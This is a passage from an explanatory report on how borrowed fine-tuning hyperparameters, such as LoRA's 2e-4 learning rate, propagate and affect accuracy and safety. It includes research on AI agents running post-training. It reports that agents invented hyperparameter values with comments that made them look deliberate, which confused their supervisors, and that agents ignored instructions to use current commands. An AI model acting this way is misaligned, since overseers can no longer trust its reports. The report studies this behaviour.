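Mistral's LoRA recipe had a similar problem. With a batch size of 1 and ten epochs, 1,000 examples give 10,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.0001. IBM's top recommendation gives about 160 updates at half that rate. It is also easy to copy a batch size without checking how the original software filled each batch. A batch of one can hold thousands of tokens if the software packs many examples into each long sequence, but may hold only a single short question if it doesn't.

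IBM's recommendations don't support a fixed ratio of alpha to rank, since the eight LoRA settings on the final list have ratios from 1/16 to 16. All four LoRA settings for Mistral use the lowest learning rate the team tested, so a lower one might have done better. For a developer, the most useful result may be that trying the top four settings brought nearly all the available improvement in three of the four cases (all but Mistral with LoRA).

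Defaults also enter experiments that compare methods. *Comparative Analysis of Efficient Adapter-Based Fine-Tuning* (Siddiqui, Sheikh and colleagues, 2025) trained three small models with nine kinds of adapter and with full fine-tuning. It used the library defaults throughout, again with a learning rate of 0.00005, to isolate the effect of the adapters. LoRA scored 4.5 to 9.5 points below full fine-tuning across the three models. The paper attributes the differences between adapters to the adapters' designs. But LoRA often needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, at least on larger models, so the shared default may partly explain why LoRA scored lower.

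### What agents choose

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, write files and search the web to reach a goal. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model (one that has only been pre-trained), a test on which to raise its score, one H100 processor and ten hours. The agents got no starter code, training data or settings. Pairing four base models with seven tests produced 28 tasks, on subjects from school maths to health advice.

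Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Most scripts used TRL or Hugging Face's basic trainer, so any setting an agent left out took the library's default. The researchers found only one use of DPO across all the agents.

Only Claude models used GRPO, always after a round of supervised fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. GPT-5.3 Codex used LoRA in nearly every task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro trained all the weights in about two-thirds of its tasks. Kimi K2.5 used QLoRA, the 4-bit version of LoRA, in over half its scripts.

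Supervised fine-tuning was in many ways a sensible choice. Base models often fail these tests because they put the answer in the wrong format, and a few thousand good examples can fix that quickly. Time was also short. In one run, Opus 4.5 began training on about 203,000 examples, but the command timed out after almost six hours, with training 38% complete. Opus 4.5 then cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished training.

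Reinforcement learning also works badly on a model that almost never succeeds. In GRPO, a group of answers is informative only if some score higher than others. The base models solved about 1.7% of the problems from AIME 2025, a math competition. If all the problems were equally hard, a group of eight answers would include a correct one only 1 − 0.983⁸ ≈ 13% of the time. At an accuracy of 65%, about 97% of groups would contain both right and wrong answers. So it makes sense to start with supervised fine-tuning and turn to GRPO later, if there is time.

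The scores don't show that the agents should have used more GRPO either. Sonnet 4.6, which used it most, had the highest score of any agent on a programming test, but its overall average was 16.4%, compared with 23.2% for Opus 4.6. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The other explanation is that supervised fine-tuning is familiar. Rank and colleagues note that it is easy for agents because it is so common on the internet, and therefore in their training data. The time limit can't be the whole explanation, since several agents stopped long before reaching it. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three hours.

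*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found stronger evidence of habit in the records of 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. It compared three programs that run language models as agents. Agents in Claude Code began with full fine-tuning 72% of the time, while those in Codex CLI began with LoRA or a similar method 90% of the time. The difference was in the same direction for all 28 combinations of test and base model. If the agents had been fitting their method to the task, their choices should have varied more with the task and less with the program.

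The agents rarely changed their approach later. Of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs, only 74 (2.1%) differed in the training algorithm, the data source or the sequence of stages. Between these changes, the agents adjusted learning rates, reformatted data and fixed bugs.

Sticking to one approach can be reasonable when there is time for only about four runs. To test whether it hurt the agents' results, Lim and colleagues took three runs by Claude Code with Opus 4.6, one for each of three tests, and copied each run partway through. They told the copy to switch to a particular alternative and gave it the time that the original had left. Each copy scored higher than its original, by as much as 17.44 points on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems. When they asked the agent to reconsider its approach without suggesting an alternative, it kept the same approach every time.

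That experiment shows that a better route existed, but not that the agent could have known about it. The researchers chose the moment and the alternative themselves, and there were only three runs. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. An evaluating agent studied the partly trained models and advised the main agent, which adopted all 22 suggestions about details such as hyperparameters and output format, but none of the 21 that would have changed its approach. In one case, the main agent wrote a reinforcement-learning script but never ran it.

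Clear instructions give an even cleaner test, because ignoring one can't be explained as just a sensible choice under a deadline. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), agents attempted four machine-learning research projects. The coding agent kept using an outdated command for a cloud service, although its instructions and the current documentation gave the new one. It also reverted to old versions of research libraries, particularly after an error. This was a case study with 2025 models, and it concerned software more than training methods.

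Trehan and Chopra observed that when the agent wrote code for the baselines, it often made up its own hyperparameter values, with comments beside them, instead of looking up the ones in the plan. The human supervisors then had trouble telling which conditions each experiment had run under. A comment beside a number can make the number look carefully chosen. Trehan and Chopra's remedy was a separate configuration file, with a reminder in every prompt to use it.

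Common web material can't explain all of the agents' choices. It could explain why they all prefer supervised fine-tuning, but then they should also agree about LoRA, and they don't. That difference more likely comes from how each company trained its model afterwards, or from the software around the model. Nobody has traced either preference to particular web pages. The most likely explanation is that the agents started with supervised fine-tuning because it was a good first choice, which they would probably have made anyway, and then stayed with it out of habit.

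More recent work suggests that better-sourced advice can reduce reliance on rules of thumb and unsourced numbers. The multi-agent system *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) starts each task by choosing candidate methods from a library of more than 300 research papers. It then changes one component at a time to isolate the effect of each change. This table gives the overall PostTrainBench scores.

| System | Score |
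|---|---|
| Base models, untrained | 7.53 |
| Best agent in March 2026 | 23.2 |
| Claude Code with GLM-5.2 | 31.70 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.23 |
| TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 | 39.02 |
| Developers' own instruction-tuned models | 51.14 |

With the same language model, TrainExplorer changed its training objective or data source from one run to the next 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. Lim and colleagues used a different definition, so the 9.5% doesn't mean that agents had become more flexible since August. On the smallest base model, removing the planning step lowered the score from 37.77 to 32.51, and letting the system change several components at once lowered it to 34.22.

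The planning step gave the agents both more options and better evidence, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The system's developers selected papers partly by citations and venue prestige. These are weak guarantees of a careful comparison, since 46 of the 64 LoRA papers that Lee and colleagues audited used a fixed learning rate. A library of papers at least records the experimental conditions, so an agent can look up the model and data behind a setting.

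### Inherited settings in alignment research

Safety researchers borrow settings for the same reasons as everyone else. They rarely want to study the settings themselves, and searching for good ones takes a lot of compute.

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) is unusually candid about how numbers enter training runs. Plaut used DPO to train four open models, first to be safe and then to be helpful, and measured how much of the safety remained. The training used simulated tasks in which an agent can do harm while carrying out a legitimate request. In one, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's medication but doesn't say how much, and a careless agent guesses.

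Plaut used a beta of 0.1 because it is "considered the default", citing TRL as an example. The LoRA ranks of 16 and 64 came from 2025 work by Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, which Plaut cites for the finding that rank 64 is nearly indistinguishable from full fine-tuning. Plaut wanted to check this with full fine-tuning but didn't have enough memory. The study therefore assumed that the finding held for a kind of task on which nobody had tested it.

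Plaut did test the borrowed beta, by repeating every run at 0.05. The measure of persistence compares three models:

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

Persistence averaged 84% at both betas. Persistence would be 84%, for example, if helpfulness training alone gave a safety score of 1.0, safety training alone gave 2.0, and the two in sequence gave 1.84. The results at rank 64 were roughly the same as at rank 16.

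Persistence varied around the average. For Mistral NeMo, it was 79% at a beta of 0.05 and 64% at 0.1, while for Qwen 2.5 it was 88% and 105%, all with wide margins of error. The test was also mild, because a lower beta lets a model move further from its starting point, and it might then lose more of its safety training. For ordinary DPO, Pan and colleagues found best betas as low as 0.005, a tenth of Plaut's lower value.

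Plaut probably tested only two values of beta because of the computing time required. The study needed 480 training configurations at about 20 hours of processor time each, or about 400 days in total. Testing a third value as thoroughly would have added about 200 days.

Settings also pass from one safety study to the next. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that some of them then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. For open models, they used rank-stabilized LoRA with a rank of 32 and an alpha of 64. This follows the familiar rule α = 2r, but rank-stabilized LoRA divides alpha by the square root of the rank, so the multiplier is about 11 instead of 2. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues started from the same rank and alpha, then varied the setup. They produced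 the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, and also in a model with half a billion weights. So the original rank did not cause the misalignment, although the settings may still affect its strength.

Taraghi and colleagues wanted results that would apply to ordinary practice, so they trained their LoRA models with the most common rank (4), alpha (16) and dropout (0.1) in the public files. This is a good way to choose settings for studying what typical users will experience, but a poor one for studying how safe LoRA can be. The combination may also be less typical than it looks, since the three values may seldom occur together.

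### Whether settings change safety

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), by Kim, Kwak and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence that these numbers affect safety. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more likely to answer dangerous requests. Kim and colleagues showed that much of this effect, which many people had thought unavoidable, came from poor training choices. By choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps, they cut the share of unsafe responses from 16% to about 5%, and the models remained as useful as before.

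They measured safety by keyword matching, in which a program looks for phrases typical of a refusal. This method counts nonsense as unsafe if it contains no such phrase, and can count a harmful answer as safe if it begins with an apology. Some of the improvement could therefore come from models that broke down less often or apologised more. But a threefold reduction is large, and it required no special safety method or extra safety data.

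Taraghi and colleagues concluded instead that hyperparameters play a secondary role. They fine-tuned four instruction-following models on harmless conversations, using four methods. LoRA and IA³ change how the model's layers compute, while Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning train a few artificial tokens that precede the user's text. The researchers then used another language model, Llama Guard 2, to judge each model's answers to 330 harmful requests.

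Across all the models, safety fell by an average of 2.58 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. The method and the starting model mattered more than the training settings. LoRA and IA³ tended to preserve or improve safety, while the two prompt-based methods tended to reduce it. Of the four starting models, only Gemma became significantly less safe on average. Learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.001 gave similar results, even though the second is 50 times the first.

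That last finding, that the learning rate made little difference to safety, applies only to the models that still worked after fine-tuning. Of the 264 fine-tuned models, the researchers removed ten that failed to run properly and 19 whose answers had become far less useful. These failures occurred mostly at the high learning rate or with particular combinations of method and data. The researchers reasonably argue that nobody would deploy such a model, but because these models were removed, the finding doesn't mean that a developer can pick any rate.

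A smaller test in the same study also weakens the conclusion. The researchers varied one setting for each of three methods and measured how many points safety changed from the starting models.

| Method | Smallest value | Middle value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4, 8 or 16 | +4.9 | +6.1 | +7.1 |
| Prompt-Tuning, 20, 50 or 100 artificial tokens | −6.3 | −8.2 | −13.2 |
| P-Tuning, 20, 50 or 100 artificial tokens | −15.3 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

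Changing the rank in LoRA changed safety by about two points. Increasing the number of artificial tokens in P-Tuning from 20 to 50 turned a 15-point loss into a small gain, a larger change than most of the differences between methods. With only four starting models, none of these differences in safety was statistically significant, so the P-Tuning result could be due to chance. It is still hard to reconcile with the claim that such settings don't alter the broad pattern.

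A model's starting score also limits how much it can improve. Llama began at 94 and Gemma at 92, so neither could gain much, while Mistral began at 55. LoRA's average gain probably comes largely from Mistral, so a developer who starts from a safer model shouldn't expect seven extra points.

Settings had a clearer effect on fairness. The researchers tested this with questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, such as whether a boy or a girl is bad at maths. The correct response is that nobody can tell. Models trained at the lower learning rate kept more of their accuracy on these questions than models trained at the higher one.

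The two studies are compatible. Kim and colleagues searched over several settings together for the best result, while Taraghi and colleagues compared a few fixed values to look for a consistent trend. They also measured safety differently. Together, the studies support the modest claim that a bad combination of settings can make a model considerably less safe, but that no single setting has the same effect on every model and method.

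A developer who tunes settings for accuracy won't necessarily find safe ones. Halfon and colleagues ranked their settings by task scores alone, so their recommendations could be better or worse for safety than the defaults they replaced. None of PostTrainBench's seven tests measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so an agent could weaken a model's refusals while raising its maths score and still get full credit for the maths.

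### Whether folklore is to blame

Showing that bad settings make models less safe is much easier than showing that folklore led people to those settings. To show the second, a researcher would have to find a developer who used a harmful setting, trace the setting to a tutorial or a default, and show that the developer would otherwise have chosen a better one. No study covered here does all three for a safety failure.

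The size of the effect depends heavily on the last condition. Suppose a popular tutorial recommends settings that lead to unsafe responses 16% of the time, while good settings would lead to them 5% of the time, as in Kim and colleagues' results. If half the tutorial's readers would otherwise have guessed settings just as bad, and the other half would have found good ones, the average rate without the tutorial would be 10.5%. The tutorial would therefore raise the rate by 5.5 percentage points, not 11. If most readers would have guessed worse settings, the tutorial would have made their models safer.

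IBM's results come closest to tracing a borrowed number from its source to its effect on a model, though they measure accuracy, not safety. Halfon and colleagues looked for advice on full fine-tuning, found none, used the library's defaults and got far lower scores than a hyperparameter search could give. Even here, the low scores were partly due to a lack of rules of thumb. Where a model's developers had published a recipe, as for Llama with LoRA, using it worked almost as well as IBM's own recommendation.

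Popular settings can also be safe by accident. In Taraghi and colleagues' smaller test, LoRA at the most common rank and alpha raised the average safety score by 4.9 points, although most people who uploaded files with these settings were probably thinking about memory or accuracy. Plaut's main result was the same at the default beta and at half that value.

The missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect for agents, because they leave a record of every command, web search and file. A researcher could find runs where an agent copied a learning rate from a page it had just read, test the finished models for refusals, and repeat the training with a tuned rate. People usually leave only a configuration file that contains the rank and alpha but not the learning rate, with no note of where any of these values came from.

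## How a number can be checked, and who is expected to do it

Checking a borrowed number is mostly reading. A developer has to find out who recommends it now, who used it first, and with which model, data and other settings. The advice to use a learning rate of 2e-4 (0.0002) for LoRA is good to practise on, because its early history is public and several groups have since measured the best rate for newer models.

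### Who recommends 0.0002

Red Hat's sample code uses the rate with a LoRA rank of 16, a Hugging Face example for TRL uses it with a rank of 256, and one developer's LoRA experiments on GitHub use it with a rank of 1.

Examples like these suggest that the rate works tolerably at very different ranks. They don't show that it is the best rate at any of them, and their agreement is weak evidence if each writer took the number from an earlier example.

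### The condition that the short version leaves out

The obvious place to look for the origin of "Use 2e-4 for LoRA" is *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the 4-bit version of LoRA. Its appendix lists a learning rate of 0.0002 (2e-4) for Meta's original LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion weights, but 0.0001 for those with 33 and 65 billion. The research group's code page, UW NLP's *QLoRA*, also recommends 0.0001 for any model above 13 billion, a condition the rule of thumb leaves out.

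Batch size probably doesn't explain the larger models' lower learning rate. Most of them did train with larger batches, up to 64 examples instead of 16. But on one dataset, OASST1, all four model sizes had batches of 16 and 1,875 updates, and the two larger models still had half the learning rate of the smaller ones.

It is less clear that the larger models needed the lower rate. *Hyperparameter grid search for LLaMA models on Alpaca dataset for QLoRA finetuning* (Dettmers, 2023) lists scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from many training runs. The two largest models both scored best at a rate of 0.0002. Dettmers may have had other reasons for using the lower rate, or other runs that supported it, but nothing in this list favours 0.0001 for those sizes.

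For the smallest model, with seven billion weights, the list supports the number well. Six of the ten best configurations used 0.0002 and four used 0.0003. The best configuration averaged 40.8% over three runs at 0.0002, while the best at 0.0003 scored 40.4% in a single run. Several runs at 0.0005 scored about 36%, hardly better than the 35.3% of a model after only ten updates, and runs at 0.005 did no better than guessing. Dettmers's search therefore found a good range, from about 0.0002 to 0.0003, more than a single best value.

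(The heading of the list gives the best score for this model as 40.08, but the entry itself is 0.4080. Anyone who quoted the heading would pass on two swapped digits.)

The number is older than QLoRA, though. The LoRA paper used 0.0002 in 2021 for GPT-2 and, after tuning the learning rate, for GPT-3. It used rates between 0.00006 and 0.0005 for other models. Dettmers and colleagues may have started from the 2021 value or found it independently, but their own search is better evidence for it than a citation would have been.

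### The settings that came with it

This table gives the conditions for three of these uses of 0.0002. The multiplier is alpha divided by the rank.

| Who used it | Model | Data | Batch | Rank | Alpha | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA's inventors | GPT-2 | Turning structured data into sentences | 8 | 4 | 32 | 8 |
| Dettmers and colleagues | LLaMA, 7 and 13 billion weights | Instructions and conversations | 16 | 64 | 16 | 0.25 |
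| Hugging Face | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Reasoning examples | 4 | 256 | 16 | 0.0625 |

One learning rate could plausibly suit all three, even though their multipliers differ by a factor of 128. Under Adam, the size of the first updates depends roughly on alpha times the learning rate, because the rank cancels out. Alpha is 16 or 32 in every row, so the first updates differ by at most a factor of two, other things being equal.

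That may be why 0.0002 has worked at so many ranks, but people rarely mention that the rate comes from setups in which alpha was 16 or 32. If a developer follows the α = 2r rule at rank 256, alpha becomes 512, and the first updates at a learning rate of 0.0002 are 16 times as large as they would be with an alpha of 32.

### What later tests found

Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab tested learning rates much more broadly in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). They trained 14 Llama and Qwen models on the Tulu 3 instruction data, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and tried a range of rates for each. They kept alpha at 32 throughout. They compared losses instead of grading answers, because losses are less noisy.

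Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning (9.8 in their fitted formula), whatever the model's size. The best LoRA rate barely depended on the rank, changing by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. The researchers have no adequate theory for the factor of ten, and it may not hold everywhere. LoRA's inventors had settled on a rate for GPT-3 that was 40 times their rate for full fine-tuning, though they applied LoRA only to attention matrices, not to all layers as Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab did.

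The company turned such results into a formula for users of Tinker, its fine-tuning service. Thinking Machines Lab's *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters* gives the recommended LoRA rate as

0.00005 × 10 × (2000/H)^P

where H is the model's hidden size, the number of values that represent each token inside it. P is 0.0775 for Qwen models and 0.781 for Llama models. The factor of ten is the LoRA multiplier, and for full fine-tuning it becomes 1.

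| Model | Hidden size | Rate from the formula | 0.0002 as a share of that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 2,048 | 0.00049 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4,096 | 0.00029 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 8,192 | 0.00017 | 120% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 4,096 | 0.00047 | 42% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 5,120 | 0.00046 | 43% |

By this formula, 0.0002 is close to the best rate for large Llama models and less than half the best rate for the others. Doubling a Llama model's hidden size from 4,096 to 8,192 lowers the formula's rate by 42%. This fits the old condition in *QLoRA*, where Dettmers and colleagues halved their rate between LLaMA models with the same two hidden sizes.

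Thinking Machines Lab checked the formula against exhaustive sweeps and reports a "regret" of less than 0.5%. Regret is the extra loss from using the formula, divided by the lowest loss in the sweep. If the best rate gave a loss of 0.800, the formula's rate would give less than 0.804. The company calibrated the formula only for Llama and Qwen, and according to its *tinker_cookbook.hyperparam_utils.get_lr*, the software returns an error for any other model family. This is inconvenient for Gemma users, but it keeps the formula from becoming a rule of thumb for models it hasn't been tested on.

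In a newer study, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained Qwen3 and Llama models on data from four of Baseten's customers. They found a different best learning rate for LoRA, 0.001, for models from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, with no clear dependence on size. They estimate that using 0.001 everywhere, instead of tuning the rate for each case, raises the loss by less than 0.01 nats (the unit for a loss based on natural logarithms). A rise of 0.01 nats lowers the typical probability of a correct token by about 1%.

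The two studies agree that LoRA needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, but their best LoRA rates for the eight-billion-weight Llama differ by a factor of 3.5. They may disagree less than they seem to about how model size affects the best rate. Baseten's Llama models had only one, three and eight billion weights. Over that range, Tinker's formula predicts that the best rate falls by less than a factor of two, which a sweep with widely spaced rates could miss. The overall difference in rates probably comes from the data, the batch size or another setting. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which, because the datasets came from customers.

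Lee and colleagues also found a best learning rate above 0.0002. On their maths task with a small Gemma model, ordinary LoRA scored about three points lower at 0.0002 than at 0.00063.

The evidence on whether the best learning rate depends on LoRA rank is less settled. According to the summary of a 2026 conference paper, *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, the best rate changes whenever the rank does. Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab found almost no change, but they kept alpha fixed and scaled the LoRA update by alpha divided by the rank. The best rate could easily depend on the rank if alpha were set differently, so the two results needn't conflict.

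Judging by these tests, 0.0002 is a cautious starting point for LoRA with an alpha of 16 or 32. It is unlikely to ruin a run at those values, but it is probably too low for most of the newer models, by a factor of 1.5 to 5.

### What TRL's reproduction tested

Hugging Face reports that it reproduced the findings of *LoRA Without Regret* in TRL. It trained SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, for 500 steps of GRPO on maths problems. One run used LoRA at rank 1 with a learning rate of 0.00001, and the other used full fine-tuning at 0.000001. The two runs' average rewards followed nearly the same curve during training, and LoRA used much less memory.

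This is useful evidence that LoRA can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at rank 1. It doesn't test the factor of ten, because Hugging Face built that factor into the comparison and shows no other rates. It also provides no evidence about 0.0002, which is for a different kind of training.

An example of supervised fine-tuning in the same guide does use the familiar 0.0002, with an alpha of 16. For the Qwen model in that example, Tinker's formula gives about 0.0005, and the original study, which the guide describes, used an alpha of 32. The first updates in the example are therefore only about a fifth as large as the study's results would suggest.

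Hugging Face also writes in its guide that the study recommends an effective batch size below 32. Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab reported a trend but set no threshold. They found that LoRA's performance falls more than full fine-tuning's as batches grow, that the gap was smaller at a batch size of 32, and that both methods did best with small batches. In its advice for Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab suggests batches of about 128 for supervised fine-tuning and adds, "We're not confident about them!"

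### A sweep for one model

Reading narrows the range of sensible rates, but it can't settle which is best for a particular model and dataset. A small sweep can.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Sweep case study* tests six learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.003 on the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1, with one run each. It picks 0.0003, which had the lowest training loss at the last step, and the company notes how close this is to the formula's 0.00029. But the neighbouring rates tested were 0.0001 and 0.001, so the result shows only that the best rate probably lies between those two, and it would fit a best rate of 0.0002 equally well. The last training loss is also a poor basis for choosing if the run lasts several epochs, because memorising the training data lowers it.

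For a developer who wants to test 0.0002 on a model with seven or eight billion weights, a better design would have these parts:

- **Rates:** 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0004, 0.0008 and 0.0016. Each is double the last, and most are above 0.0002 because the newer evidence points that way.
- **Seeds:** the same three for every rate, which makes 15 runs. Each seed should change both LoRA's starting values and the order of the examples.
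- **Fixed settings:** the model, data, rank, alpha, batch size, number of epochs and learning-rate schedule.
- **Evaluation:** 500 held-out questions for choosing the rate and another 500 for comparing the chosen rate with 0.0002, plus some requests that the model should refuse.

The second set of questions matters because the best score in any sweep is partly luck. Lee and colleagues' LoRA runs varied with a standard deviation of 0.79 points. If the developer's runs vary as much, the average of three runs has a standard error of 0.79/√3, or about 0.46 points. Even if all five rates were equally good, the highest of the five averages would be about half a point above the true score. The averages for two rates would have to differ by about 1.8 points for an ordinary 95% test to distinguish them.

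The check includes refusal requests because a rate that gives a score one point higher on the questions could still make the model answer dangerous requests. Without them, the developer would discover this only after release.

### What the sweep costs

Raschka reported that ordinary LoRA took 1.85 hours and 21 gigabytes of memory per run, while QLoRA took 2.79 hours and 14 gigabytes. Raschka describes QLoRA as 39% slower, but it took 51% longer, an error a reader can find by dividing the two times. This table assumes runs similar to Raschka's, 15 minutes to grade each model automatically, and Diehl's price of about $43 a day for a processor.

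| Design | Runs | Processor hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sweep, ordinary LoRA | 15 | 31.5 | $56 |
| Full sweep, QLoRA | 15 | 45.6 | $82 |
| Two stages, ordinary LoRA | 9 | 18.9 | $34 |

In the two-stage design, the developer runs each rate once, then runs two more seeds for 0.0002 and for the best of the other rates. This saves about $22, but the developer may discard a good rate after one unlucky run. At these prices the developer's time costs more than the processor, so the main expense is writing the held-out questions and developing a reliable way to grade the answers. The developer can reuse both for every later decision about the model.

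The cost grows in proportion to the length of a run. If one run takes a week, 15 of them cost about $4,500, and most teams would sweep on part of the data instead. But short runs benefit from a higher learning rate, because LoRA's matrix B starts at zero and changes to A have little effect at first. Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab have preliminary evidence that the best LoRA rate is about 15 times the full fine-tuning rate for runs of under about 100 steps, compared with ten times for longer runs. A team that ran an 80-step pilot could therefore choose a rate about 50% too high for the real run.

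### What each result would justify

| Result | What the developer can conclude |
|---|---|
| 0.0002 is within about two points of the best rate | Keeping 0.0002 is reasonable for this model and data. The sweep hasn't shown that it is the best. |
| A higher rate wins clearly, and again on the second set of questions | Use the higher rate here. The rule fails for this setup but may hold for others. |
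| The best rate is 0.0001 or 0.0016 | The best value may be outside the range. Add a rate beyond that end before choosing. |
| All five rates score about the same | Compare them with the untrained model. Either the rate doesn't matter much here or the training taught the model nothing. |
| One seed collapses at a rate where the others do well | That rate is close to being unstable. Choose a lower one, even if its average is slightly worse. |

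None of these results would prove or refute "use 2e-4 for LoRA" as general advice. Testing a general claim requires several model families, sizes and datasets, which is why the studies by Thinking Machines Lab and Baseten are stronger evidence than any single team's sweep. Still, a team that publishes its result with the settings attached gives the next developer with a similar model more useful information than the number alone.

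### TRL's paper index

Few developers will trace every setting as far as this, so it helps if someone has recorded the source beside the number. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* does this for many of the methods that TRL supports. Each entry has a short script, and many of the settings in it have a comment with a quotation or a section number. In the entry for *DAPO*, for instance, the comments beside 0.2 and 0.28, the two limits on how far an update can go, cite section 4.1 of that paper. One setting for another method has a link to a comment in an online discussion of code, so readers can at least see that its source is weak.

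The entry for *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the original GRPO paper, contains a mistake. A comment in the script says the paper "doesn't specify its hyperparameters", so Hugging Face supplies settings from a later paper on DeepSeek-R1. But *DeepSeekMath* lists most of its hyperparameters in one paragraph of its section on training and evaluation.

| Setting | *DeepSeekMath* | Hugging Face's replacement |
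|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Maximum length, in tokens | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| Training batch size | 1,024 | 512 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | not set |
| Clip range, which limits each update | not given in that section | 10 |

Running this script to reproduce *DeepSeekMath* would mean training with a beta 40 times smaller than in the paper and allowing answers 32 times longer. Hugging Face's comment is correct only about the clip range, and only judging by that section. The omission is odd because TRL's default for beta was once 0.04, the value in the paper. The index also includes instructions for reading papers from the command line, a method recommended for coding agents, and the example command uses *DeepSeekMath*.

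The comment did make the mistake easy to find, because it makes a definite claim about a named paper, which a reader can check in a few minutes. If Hugging Face had written the replacement settings without a comment, most readers would have assumed they came from *DeepSeekMath*.

Citing the section of a paper that a number came from also doesn't guarantee that the number means the same thing in the new setting. The *DAPO* script sets the batch size per processor to 512, with a comment that this is the paper's mini-batch size. That is correct on one processor, but on eight the same line gives a mini-batch size of 4,096.

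TRL's maintainers and outside contributors do this work. The index mainly catches numbers whose source is missing or doesn't contain them. No known study has examined whether it leads people to train better models.

### Conference checklists

Large machine-learning conferences ask researchers to fill in a checklist when they submit a paper. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has asked whether the paper specifies its training details, including the hyperparameters and how the researchers chose them, and whether it reports error bars. Reviewers can compare the answers with the paper.

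In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a checklist along with a policy that encouraged researchers to release their code. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues reported in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2021) that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half the year before to about three-quarters. It is hard to say how much the checklist contributed, because the policy was introduced at the same time and sharing code was already becoming more common.

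A checklist catches settings that researchers forgot to report, but it is much worse at catching a bad comparison, because a researcher can truthfully report that every method used a learning rate of 0.00002. Most of the LoRA papers in Lee and colleagues' audit had appeared at major conferences or in journals, and most used a fixed learning rate. Asking how many learning rates the researchers tried for the baseline and how many for the new method would address this problem more directly.

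### Replication

In replication projects such as the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, volunteers choose a published paper, try to reproduce its results and write up what happened. Many are students doing it for a course. They can find missing settings, errors in code and results that depended on a lucky run.

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), by Edward Raff, is the best-known attempt to measure how often this succeeds. Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the original code and succeeded with 63.5%. He found that papers that specified their hyperparameters were more likely to be reproducible. The 255 papers date from 1984 to 2017 and one person chose them, so the percentage is a poor guide to current work on language models. The link between reported hyperparameters and reproducibility is more likely to still hold,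 since a missing learning rate is as much of an obstacle now as it was then.

Repeating an experiment exactly can also reproduce a misleading result, such as PiSSA's lead over LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00002. To find the problem, the volunteers would have to try other learning rates, which takes more runs than copying the original settings.

### Code review

In code review, a second programmer reads a change before it becomes part of the software. In open-source libraries, maintainers do most of this work, often unpaid or alongside other jobs. Devanbu and colleagues noted good evidence that code review improves code in general.

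Code review is less suited to catching bad numbers than broken code. A reviewer who sees beta set to 0.1 can check that the code runs, but can't tell from the change whether 0.1 is a good value. Inherited defaults are even harder to check because they may not appear in the change. When TRL's DPO trainer took its learning rate of 0.00005 from Transformers, the number didn't have to appear in the new code, so a reviewer could have read every line without seeing it.

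Automatic tests can catch some errors that reviewers miss, such as the one in gradient accumulation, which survived in code that many people had read. Maintainers could also require a source for every new default, in the style of the paper index, so that reviewers have something to check.

### Corrected documentation

Documentation gets corrected only if someone notices a mistake and the maintainers agree to fix it. This process worked well for Tinker's advice on learning rates, but it left some problems unfixed.

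A December 2025 copy of Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* gave the typical learning rate for LoRA as 20 to 100 times that of full fine-tuning. It listed a factor of 32 for a Llama model with one billion weights and 128, above its own range, for one with 70 billion. Three months earlier, Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab had published the factor of ten. The company's page with the learning-rate formula also used ten, so two pages of the same documentation disagreed.

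The old factors probably came from theory. *LoRA Without Regret* includes a derivation suggesting that the ratio should be the hidden size divided by twice alpha. With an alpha of 32, this gives 2,048/64 = 32 for the smaller model and 8,192/64 = 128 for the larger one, which are exactly the numbers in the documentation. The paper rejects the derivation because the measured ratio was about ten for every model. It seems that someone built the prediction into the software and documentation, and that the experiment took months to displace it.

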